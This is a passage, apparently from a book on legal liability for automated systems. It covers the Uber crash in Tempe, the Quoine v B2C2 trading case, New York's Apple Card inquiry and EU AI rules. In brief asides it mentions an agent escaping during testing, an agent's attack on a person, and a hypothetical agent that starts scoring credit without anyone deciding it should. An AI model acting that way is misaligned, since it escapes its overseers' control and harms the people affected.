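The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also reported that people are consistently bad at monitoring automated systems, and that they get worse as the system becomes more reliable because they stop expecting it to fail. Uber had relied on this kind of monitoring and had done little to keep drivers alert.

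These findings do not settle who was legally at fault. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in damages lawsuits over the accidents they cover. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber soon closed its Arizona testing program and settled with Herzberg's family. Because of the settlement, no civil court ruled on the company's conduct.

According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the criminal case to Yavapai County because Maricopa had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. The Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her March 2019 letter gave no reasons and came eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, so it is weak evidence of how the law treats a company in Uber's position.

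Polk returned the case to Maricopa County to decide on other charges and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. In September 2020, Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide, which carried a minimum of one year in prison, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The television station KTNV reported that the plea agreement allowed the offense to become a misdemeanor if she completed her probation.

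In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology and the company behind it.

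The description fits Vasquez only in part. She could have braked in time, and she was breaking a company rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. But Uber had made her the main safeguard against failures that it had chosen not to let the software handle, and the software alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Different engineers and managers made the decisions that left her in that position, as Nissenbaum's account of many hands would suggest. Uber paid a settlement, but only Vasquez was convicted. A civil jury can assign each party a share of the responsibility, as one in Florida did with Tesla and a driver in 2025.

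### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

The Singapore case was about money, and the programs that made the disputed trades did what they were programmed to do. Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market maker, meaning that it constantly offered to buy and sell so that others could trade. B2C2, an English company, traded there using its own software. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes what went wrong.

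On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped making new offers to trade ether for bitcoin, and no warning appeared because someone had disabled the notification. Over the next six days, the offers on the exchange ran out. On April 19, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price to repay the loans.

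By then the best price came from B2C2. Its program normally calculated prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who had written almost all of it, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether to keep the program running when there were too few offers. That was about 250 times the earlier market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, the exchange took 3,092.5 bitcoin from the two customers' accounts and gave them 309.25 ether, which would have cost about 12.4 bitcoin at the earlier rate. The customers had far less than 3,092.5 bitcoin, so their balances became negative.

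Quoine canceled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because under Quoine's terms a completed order was irreversible. Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts found the notice was not part of the contract.

### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's other main defense was mistake. Suppose a shop accidentally lists a $2,000 laptop for $20, and a buyer who realizes this orders one. In Singapore the contract is void if the buyer actually knew that the shop was mistaken about one of its terms, such as the price. A court can also set the contract aside if the buyer did not know of the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably. But no human on either side knew about the disputed trades when they took place, so the courts had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

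In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the relevant part of the program. In February 2020, four of the five appeal judges agreed that the programmer's knowledge was central, but they included anything he learned up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise, a trader who discovered that an exchange was failing could leave an innocently written program running to profit from it. They also considered the knowledge of whoever was running the program.

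The majority then asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. The evidence suggested that neither was true. He had first set the fallback much higher, then lowered it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. He knew that the offers might run out, but he thought a trade at the fallback price was unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. The majority accepted the trial judge's view that his programming was opportunistic but not "sinister". It added that Boonen would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" of events to know of the customers' mistake.

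B2C2 therefore won its contract claim. The trial judge had already declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much since the trades. The judge had also left the amount of damages to be decided later.

The majority also rejected the defense on a separate ground. It considered the customers mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract. It acknowledged that this ground might be enough to defeat the argument that the contracts were void, so a later court could treat at least some of what it wrote about programmers' knowledge as unnecessary to the result.

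Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He thought a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would obviously have recognized an error, since Boonen himself had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance objected that the majority's approach required a programmer to foresee the error months or years in advance. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction. He would still have allowed courts to refuse cancellation where an innocent third party had since bought the bitcoin.

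The majority replied that imagining a human review of the trades was "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to trade through programs without reserving any right to check a deal before it became binding. The email showed only what Boonen thought after the trades, and his surprise suggested that he had not planned to exploit such an error.

Mance's result seems fairer to the two customers, who had not caused the failure, and it would have denied B2C2 a windfall. The majority's rule is more predictable and gives exchanges a reason to maintain their systems and write clear cancellation terms. It is also a practical response to Matthias, since the court enforced trades that nobody had predicted because the parties had chosen to let programs trade for them.

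### Programs that learn

The majority relied on B2C2's program being "deterministic", which it defined as always producing the same output from the same input. It inferred that the program could not develop its own responses, so a court could work backwards from a trade to the intentions of the person who wrote the code. This inference does not hold for modern AI, because a trained neural network can also be deterministic, if its settings are fixed and it uses no randomness, even though no one wrote its individual responses.

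Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a program by rewarding it for profits in simulated markets, and the program had learned to quote 10 bitcoin per ether whenever other offers ran out. Boonen would not have chosen that price, so he could not have given his reasons for it. If he had never noticed the behavior, he would have had no actual knowledge that the program exploited other traders' mistakes. A rule based only on actual knowledge would favor the companies that understood their programs least.

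Two parts of the majority's approach limit this problem. A court can consider what a reasonable person in the programmer's position would have known, which for a trained program might include what ordinary testing would have revealed. The relevant period also lasts until the contract is made, so a company that saw strange prices in its records and left the program running could not plead ignorance. These inquiries look more like negligence than a search for what the programmer intended. But a claimant who could prove only that B2C2 should have known would also have to show unconscionable conduct, which is difficult if nobody at the company was paying attention.

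The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for AI that might be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance's test would be easier to apply to such a system because it depends on how a reasonable person would view the result, regardless of who or what produced it. But he designed it for canceling contracts, which cannot undo a death or a cyberattack. It also would not help where a statute requires proof that the defendant acted intentionally, as hacking laws do, because a reasonable observer's later reaction does not show what the defendant intended at the time.

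## New York's investigation of the Apple Card, 2019 to 2021

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Customers who asked about their credit limits that November learned only that an algorithm had set them, whereas the courts in the Singapore case could ask a programmer why he had chosen a price of 10 bitcoin. New York's financial regulator then spent 16 months examining whether the bank had discriminated against women, and found no violation.

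### The complaints and the first answers

On November 7, 2019, the Danish software developer David Heinemeier Hansson began tweeting about his Apple Card limit, which was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where spouses jointly own most of what they acquire while married. *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* (Telford, 2019) reported that her credit score was higher than his.

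His wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, wrote in *About the Apple Card* (2019) that she had never made a late payment, had no debts, and had held credit in the United States far longer than her husband. Representatives told her "It's just the algorithm" and gave her no way to make her case. After the tweets spread, a manager raised her limit to match her husband's without any real explanation. She disliked that too, because she saw it as a favor that people without money or an audience would not get.

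Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, reported a tenfold gap between his credit limit and his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets. He also said it was hard to reach a human who could correct it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple gets in trouble over the ‘sexism’ of its new Apple Card* (2019).

Goldman answered on November 10 that it assessed each applicant's own income and creditworthiness, so members of one family could get very different results. Apple did not immediately respond to the Washington Post. The next day Carey Halio, the head of Goldman's retail bank, said that the bank did not know applicants' gender or marital status and had worked with an outside firm to guard against unintended bias. She offered to reconsider limits that customers thought too low, according to MacRumors (2019). Gizmodo reported that the bank also suggested many of the disappointed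 customers had mostly used supplemental cards on a spouse's account.

Not knowing an applicant's gender doesn't prevent a lender from discriminating, because other data can act as proxies for it. Leaving gender out can itself hurt women. If women repay more reliably than men with the same record, a model that cannot tell them apart will score both at the average, which is too low for the women. In an experiment on one lender's data, *Improving Fairness in Credit Lending Models using Subgroup Threshold Optimization* (2024) found that creditworthy women were 1 to 6 percent more likely to be refused when the model left out gender. American law nonetheless forbids lenders to use gender, as MIT Technology Review's *There’s an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) pointed out.

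Linda Lacewell, head of the New York State Department of Financial Services, announced an inquiry on November 9. The Department supervises about 1,500 banks and other financial institutions, including Goldman Sachs Bank USA, which has a New York charter. Her spokesman said that an algorithm that discriminated against women "intentionally or not" would violate New York law, according to Banking Dive. The Department therefore began from the position that a lender is responsible for what its model does, even if nobody intended the result.

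### The Department's method and findings

According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), investigators reviewed several thousand pages of records and written responses from Goldman and Apple, met with both companies, and interviewed witnesses and applicants who had complained. They looked first for disparate treatment, such as a policy of giving women lower limits or judging them by a different standard, and found no evidence of it.

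To test for disparate impact, a specialist unit analyzed Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The data ran from the card's launch to the first complaints, a period of less than three months. The unit used regression, a standard method for estimating how much an outcome differs between two groups after accounting for other factors. A simple version for credit limits would be:

limit = a + b × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) + c × credit score + d × income + e × debt

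Here b is the average difference in credit limit between a woman and a man with the same score, income and debt. If b is close to zero, the lender is treating similar applicants alike. The Department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no violation of fair lending law. It did not publish its own equation, the characteristics it controlled for, or the size of any remaining difference.

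The Department also asked Goldman to explain its decision on each person who had complained of discrimination. In every case the bank could name the factors responsible, such as credit score, income, existing debt or missed payments, and none of them was unlawful. This check could catch a single bad decision that would not show up in an average over 400,000 people, but it was less independent than the regression because the explanations came from the bank.

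Goldman also had a program to keep its model from considering prohibited traits or producing disparate impacts. The Department counted this in the bank's favor, although taking care is not by itself a defense to a disparate impact claim.

### Why spouses got different limits

Many complainants believed that spouses who share their finances are entitled to the same credit terms, which the Department called a common misconception. Lenders judge each applicant's own credit history, and investigators found that the spouses who complained typically had different scores and histories from their partners. Only one spouse might be named on the mortgage, or one might have several cards and a credit line while the other had a single card. An applicant with a long record of several kinds of loan can get better terms than someone with one or two cards who always pays in full.

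Such differences often arise when one spouse is an authorized user on the other's credit card. An account holder can usually add a spouse without the lender checking the spouse's credit history. The spouse can spend freely but builds a weaker credit record, because lenders may give authorized use less weight than an account of one's own. Depending on state law, the spouse may still be liable for the debts.

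The Apple Card did not allow authorized users at the time. A wife who had always used her husband's cards had to apply alone, and Goldman assessed her on her own, thinner credit history. Her application could include income from someone else, such as her husband, but not his credit history.

This explains how couples could get unequal limits, but the Department never published the reasons for the gap between the Heinemeier Hanssons' limits. Jamie said she had the longer credit history and the higher credit score. Her lack of debts may have counted against her if it left her with a sparse credit file, but a 20-fold difference is still hard for outsiders to explain. Within days, Goldman reviewed her file and that of Wozniak's wife again and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. Either its credit policy had allowed much higher limits all along, or it made an exception because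 of the publicity.

### Explanations and appeals

The Department criticized Goldman's customer service and transparency, although neither failing broke the law. Federal law required Goldman to give reasons when it rejected an applicant, but not when it approved one with a disappointing credit limit. Goldman also made new customers wait six months to appeal their terms. It dropped the waiting period within days of the tweets, which the Department took as evidence that the bank could have handled appeals faster from the start.

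Part of the trouble was the rush to launch. The Department described internal deadlines and pressure to meet a particular date, and thought the bank was unprepared for a model whose instant decisions might surprise people. *In the Matter of Goldman Sachs Bank USA* (2024), an order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises consumer lending, gives one reason for the pressure. According to the order, the contract set a target launch date of March 1, 2019, and let Apple seek $25 million for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused. The card came out on August 20, 2019.

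The companies made other changes during the inquiry. Apple began to explain on its website which data Goldman used, including credit reports and disposable income, and how applicants could improve their odds of approval. In June 2020 the companies started Path to Apple Card, which gives some rejected applicants a list of steps, such as paying off overdue balances, that lead to approval if completed. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. Because the program is for rejected applicants, someone approved with a low limit, like Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, gained more from the faster appeals.

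Osonde Osoba, an information scientist, argued in RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) that the companies had relied on a black box that could not produce explanations and had then given up all responsibility for its decisions. The first claim proved wrong, because Goldman later explained every decision the regulator asked about. Osoba also treated the couple's two applications as a test of the model on the same inputs, but the two applicants had separate credit histories. His complaint about responsibility was stronger, because Goldman had reasons for its decisions or could reconstruct them, yet customers could not get them until a regulator became involved.

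"The algorithm decided" gave customers nothing they could check or dispute. The Department gave that answer no weight, treating the model as Goldman's own lending policy and requiring the bank to justify the results. It accepted the bank's justifications, so it never addressed the harder question of what Goldman would have owed if its model had produced an unjustified gap that nobody at the bank had intended or noticed.

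### Goldman as lender, Apple as brand

Advertisements described the card as "created by Apple, not a bank", so Wozniak thought that Apple should share responsibility for the credit limits, even if Goldman was to blame. The Department's discrimination inquiry was nevertheless about Goldman's conduct, because the bank set the credit policy, made the lending decisions and ran the program, including customer service.

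Apple had a small part in some lending decisions. For some months after the launch, applicants whom Goldman would have rejected for lack of credit history could let Apple give Goldman a record of their Apple device purchases and the payment methods they had on file. Those approved on this second review got a credit limit of at most $2,500. Goldman ended the experiment because the data did not make its predictions more accurate. The Department found no violation in the experiment.

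In October 2024, the CFPB penalized Apple and Goldman over other problems with the card. Goldman had mishandled hundreds of thousands of disputed transactions. Apple had designed the screens customers used to report disputes, and in June 2020 it added a second form. When customers did not fill it in, Apple failed to forward their disputes to Goldman, so nobody investigated tens of thousands of them. The CFPB's *In the Matter of Apple Inc* (2024) classified Apple as a "service provider" because it helped design and operate the card, and held it liable for its own part.

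The CFPB treated the lost disputes as an unfair practice because they caused substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and no benefit to consumers or competition outweighed it. The agency did not have to prove that Apple meant to lose the disputes or that the victims belonged to a protected group. A consumer protection agency could apply the same test to unintended harm from a badly designed AI product, at least in consumer finance.

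Apple paid a $25 million penalty. The CFPB's *Apple Inc* reports that the order against Goldman required a $45 million penalty and $19.8 million for customers, and that the agency ended its order against Apple in September 2025. Apple said it strongly disagreed with how the agency had described its conduct, according to Bloomberg Government's *Goldman, Apple to Pay $89 Million After CFPB Card Probe*. These were settlements and neither concerned discrimination, but the federal agency divided responsibility much as New York had, based on which company had designed or run the part that failed.

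### What the comparison could hide

The Department relied on a controlled comparison, which cannot show whether the credit characteristics themselves put women at an unjustified disadvantage.

Suppose a lender gives a $10,000 limit to anyone with at least five accounts in their own name and $2,000 to everyone else. If 80 percent of husbands and 20 percent of wives have that many, husbands get $8,400 on average and wives $3,600. A regression that controls for the number of accounts will show no difference between men and women, whether or not people with few accounts default more often. If they do, the lender has a good reason for the rule. If they repay just as reliably, the rule gives wives an average of $4,800 less credit than husbands for no good reason.

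An analysis can miss discrimination if it adjusts for differences in credit variables that don't reflect differences in the risk of default. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) calls this included-variable bias, a term it takes from Ayres, and proposes counting credit variables only as far as they predict that risk. It also describes the opposite error, omitted-variable bias, in which an analyst leaves out something the lender had good reason to consider, such as payment history, and finds discrimination where there is none. The tweets could be criticized for omitted-variable bias, and the Department's published analysis for included-variable bias.

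Some evidence suggests that the problem is real in consumer lending. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution told Telford that women are better credit risks than men after controlling for income and other factors. If so, a lender that gives equal terms to men and women with equal files is being too strict with the women. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited an online lender and found that loans to women earned more profit than loans to men, although the pricing algorithm was neutral on its face. The audit covered prices rather than approvals or limits, and one lender's model is weak evidence about Goldman's. But the audit measured how the loans turned out, which the Department did not report doing. Few Apple Card customers could have defaulted by November 2019, but by March 2021 the Department could have checked whether women with low limits had repaid better than men with the same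 limits.

The Department wrote that income, assets and credit history are lawful grounds for a lending decision but often reflect past discrimination. Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for instance, lenders typically required women to find a male co-signer. Lenders also test new models on old lending data, which can carry the same bias forward. The Department said that credit scoring and the discrimination laws both needed to be strengthened and modernized. It saw some promise in other data, such as utility payments and cash flow, but warned that these could also be inaccurate or discriminatory. In the meantime, it advised people to open accounts in their own names.

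The Department's legal conclusion seems to depend on accepting the usual credit variables as justified. Most lenders rely on them, and a court might well have accepted them too. But the Department did not publish the raw approval rates or average limits for men and women, so readers cannot tell how large a gap the variables explained. Nor can they tell whether anyone looked for a less harmful way to predict default.

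The Department also did not explain how its investigators knew who was a woman, given that Goldman said it did not know. An auditor can infer gender from other information, but not with complete accuracy, according to a Wired article reproduced in MacSurfer's *The Apple Card Didn't 'See' Gender—and That's the Problem*. Random errors in those inferences make a gap look smaller. With equal numbers of men and women and one in ten of each mislabeled, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 8. Errors on that scale could make a modest disparity harder to detect, but would not hide a large one.

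### A regulator's report as a precedent

Goldman welcomed the finding of no fair lending violations, Banking Dive reported. The finding does not bind any court. No judge heard evidence, and no opposing expert cross-examined the bank or reran the regression. A rejected applicant who sued would have had to prove her own case, but Goldman could not have ended it simply by citing the report. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) lists the outcome in a table of cases as no evidence of deliberate discrimination, which leaves out the finding on disparate impact.

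The report is more useful as an example of how a regulator approaches a lending model. The Department has not changed its view of the law. In April 2026, it reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful in New York, even as the federal credit regulation was dropping the effects test. It cited settlements with three New York banks as examples of its enforcement powers, according to Orrick's *NYDFS reiterates companies’ fair lending obligations under state banking laws* (2026).

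The Department could examine 400,000 applications because it supervises the bank. The Heinemeier Hanssons knew only their own two credit limits and could only guess why they differed. A private plaintiff would have started with similarly little information and, under the strict reading of *Inclusive Communities*, might have lost before seeing any of Goldman's data. A commentary in the AI Incident Database called for rules on who may inspect credit algorithms, more expertise at regulators, and data on who gets loans.

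Some of that data already exists for mortgages, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to report their applications. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) used it to calculate the raw gaps between groups, then controlled for credit scores, debt, and loan size relative to the home's value to see how much of each gap they explained. Readers can compare the gaps before and after these controls and judge whether the controls are fair.

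Nobody outside the inquiry could repeat the Department's analysis of the Apple Card. In January 2022, someone filed a public records request for the 400,000 applicants' gender, race, age, income, credit scores and limits. The Department replied that June that it could not find a record containing all of that data, according to the correspondence in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). It may have held some of the items, or held them in separate files.

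## The European Union's duties for AI companies and its product liability law, 2021 to 2026

The European Union gives AI companies duties that apply before any harm occurs, whereas New York's financial regulator examined Goldman Sachs's lending model only after customers had complained. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on August 1, 2024. The act assigns duties by role, mainly to deployers and to providers, which put AI systems on the market under their own names. A separate law, the Product Liability Directive, deals with compensation and covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026.

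### The provider's duties

The AI Act bans a few practices and sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because its purpose is listed in Annex III. That list includes assessing people's creditworthiness but exempts fraud detection. A model like the one behind the Apple Card would therefore be high-risk in Europe, whether or not anyone had complained about it.

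Suppose a software company sells a credit-scoring model to banks. The company is the provider and each bank is a deployer, though a bank that builds its own model is both. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the model is on the market. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. Since the Apple Card inquiry, a provider would struggle to argue that nobody could foresee that a model might underrate women who have little credit in their own names. The duty does not initially cover a strategy that nobody could have anticipated, but the provider must update its risk assessment with what it learns once banks are using the model.

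The training and test data must be relevant, representative enough for the purpose, and as free of errors as possible. The provider must also check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. This check can require sensitive information about people, such as their ethnic origin, which European privacy law normally restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows companies to use such information to find and correct bias only if other data, including artificial data, would not work. Companies must delete the sensitive information afterwards.

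The model must automatically log events while it runs, so that investigators can later trace what happened. The provider must design it so that a bank employee can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and override or stop it. Article 14 mentions the danger that people will trust a system too much, a problem also seen in the Tempe crash. A provider whose high-risk system gave as little warning as Uber's car would struggle to show that anyone could oversee it.

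For credit scoring, the provider checks its own compliance before the sale, without an outside inspector. Afterwards, it must monitor how the model performs and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if the system may have caused a death. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a provider would have to report unlawful discrimination by its model even if nobody had intended it.

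### The deployer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank to use the model according to its instructions and assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. The bank must also ensure that any data it controls suits the model's purpose, keep the logs for at least six months, tell applicants that it uses such a system, and suspend the model if it appears dangerous. A bank that followed the instructions may be able to blame the provider if the model still went wrong, but not if the bank ignored obvious signs of trouble.

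Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Most private deployers are exempt. The bank would have to describe whom the model will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the bank will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

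A rejected applicant can also ask the bank for a clear explanation of the model's role and the main elements of the decision. A customer significantly affected by a low credit limit would have the same right, which Jamie Heinemeier Hansson did not have in the United States.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's duties in three situations. The first is when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, as when a bank markets a vendor's scoring model as its own. The second is when it substantially modifies a high-risk system, for example by retraining the model in a way the vendor's risk assessment did not cover. The third is when it changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. A bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rate loan applicants would be in the third situation, even if it had not changed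 the chatbot's code.

The chatbot's original provider is then no longer the provider of that system. The European Union's Omnibus requires it to help the bank with technical documents, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the bank with duties it cannot fulfill, because the bank does not know how the developer trained the model. The bank's best protection is to insist on a written agreement before it starts. The Act in any case requires one between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of the models and tools inside it.

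Article 25 assumes that a person chooses the system's purpose, which may not be true of an agent. Suppose a furniture shop tells a general-purpose agent to handle a backlog of requests to pay in installments, and the agent starts scoring customers' creditworthiness, though nobody at the shop decided to use AI for that. A regulator could argue that the task obviously involved credit, but the text does not settle the point.

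### General-purpose models

The Act sets separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. All of these developers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most advanced models have further duties because those models pose "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

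Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay, with possible remedies;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

These providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and most have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). The code's safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks, including loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model. Of the EU's rules, this requirement comes closest to addressing unintended strategies directly. But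 a provider that tests carefully and reduces the risk may have done all the Act requires, and its model could still harm someone.

The AI Act does not cover AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies may rely on that exemption if an agent escapes during testing.

### What applies now

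The EU had planned to apply the rules for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III from August 2, 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain practices; a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI |
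| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, with two more years for models already on the market |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; enforcement powers for national authorities; most remaining rules |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including credit scoring (originally August 2, 2026) |
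| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products under Annex I (originally August 2, 2027) |

In early December 2026, a developer of the most advanced models must comply with Article 55, but a bank can still use a scoring model without following the high-risk rules. National Law Review (2026) warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause. National enforcement is uneven because it can start only where a country has set up its authority (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

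For some systems, the delay may last beyond the official dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. If a vendor sells one copy of a scoring model before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Lenders often retrain their models on recent data, and it is unclear when retraining counts as a significant design change.

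The new ban on sexual images covers results that a provider did not intend. A provider breaks it by selling a system to make such images, but also if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards, which is in effect something like a negligence standard. A deployer breaks it only by using the system to make such images on purpose, so generating one by accident is not a violation. Legislators could apply the same rules to other harms, though the word "reproducible" would exclude an agent's one-off behavior, such as the attack on Scott Shambaugh, unless someone could make it happen again.

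### Penalties without compensation

Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For most other violations, including breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The 3 percent limit also applies to providers of general-purpose models, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine them only if they broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

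The Omnibus also extends the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office now also supervises most AI systems made by the same company as their underlying model, such as an agent that a chatbot company builds on its own model. It can inspect the company's premises, demand access to the system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily revenue until the company complies. For a company with revenue of €40 billion a year, the maximum fine under the 3 percent limit would be €1.2 billion, and the daily penalty could be about €5.5 million.

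None of this money goes to victims; the fines that the AI Office imposes go into the EU's general budget. As Cristina Frattone explains in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the Act gives individuals little more than the right to an explanation and the right to complain to an authority. Someone who wants compensation has to claim it under another law, usually the tort law of one of the 27 member states. A breach of the Act can help the claim, because a national court may treat the Act's duties as a measure of reasonable care, but the claimant still has to prove that the breach caused the harm.

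### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed on September 28, 2022 was milder. It kept each country's fault rules and aimed to make it easier for claimants to prove causation, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

If a company's hiring software rejected a qualified applicant, and the software's provider had skipped a required check for bias, the applicant would still have had to prove that the provider was at fault. She would also have had to show that the software's output caused her loss and that skipping the check was reasonably likely to have influenced that output. The court would then have presumed that skipping the check did influence the output, unless the provider proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered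 companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems, even before the applicant sued.

Frattone thought the proposal useful but full of loopholes. For systems that were not high-risk, a claimant could use the presumption only if causation was excessively difficult to prove, a standard whose meaning was unclear. The draft also seemed to exclude cases in which a person made the final decision after reading an AI recommendation. For example, a bank could have argued that its loan officer, not the model, turned the customer down.

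In February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025) reported that the technology industry had been pushing for simpler rules. The announcement also followed a summit in Paris where the American vice president, JD Vance, criticized European AI regulation, although Frattone notes that the proposal already had poor prospects. In May, the Parliament's consumer protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The EU published the formal withdrawal on October 6, 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

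Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have led to different rules in different countries (IPWatchdog, *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*, 2025). That is a weak objection on its own, since victims face 27 different bodies of tort law without the directive anyway. A better objection is that it would not have helped anyone who could not prove fault. If an agent pursued an unintended strategy even though its provider and deployer had both been careful, the victim would have recovered nothing under the directive.

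### Software as a product

Liability under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), does not require fault. The directive defines software as a product, which the 1985 law it replaces had left uncertain. The recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, in the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) add that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

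Free, open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for it, and a company that gives an app away in exchange for personal data is not exempt. Information is not a product, so the Directive would not cover an e-book with a poisonous recipe. A chatbot that suggested the same recipe would be a harder case because the chatbot is a product, but the harm would come from the information it gave.

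An injured person can sue the manufacturers of the finished product and of any defective component in it. If one company builds an agent around another company's defective model, the victim can claim the full amount from either and leave them to settle the cost between themselves. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's official representative in the EU. Distributors and some online marketplaces become liable if they cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, or their own supplier, within a month. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then sells it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. No contract term can limit what these companies owe the injured person.

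A deployer that only uses someone else's product is not on the list of liable parties. If a clinic buys an AI system that isn't defective but supervises it carelessly, a patient harmed as a result must sue the clinic under national law. The AI Liability Directive could have covered such cases.

### Proving a defect

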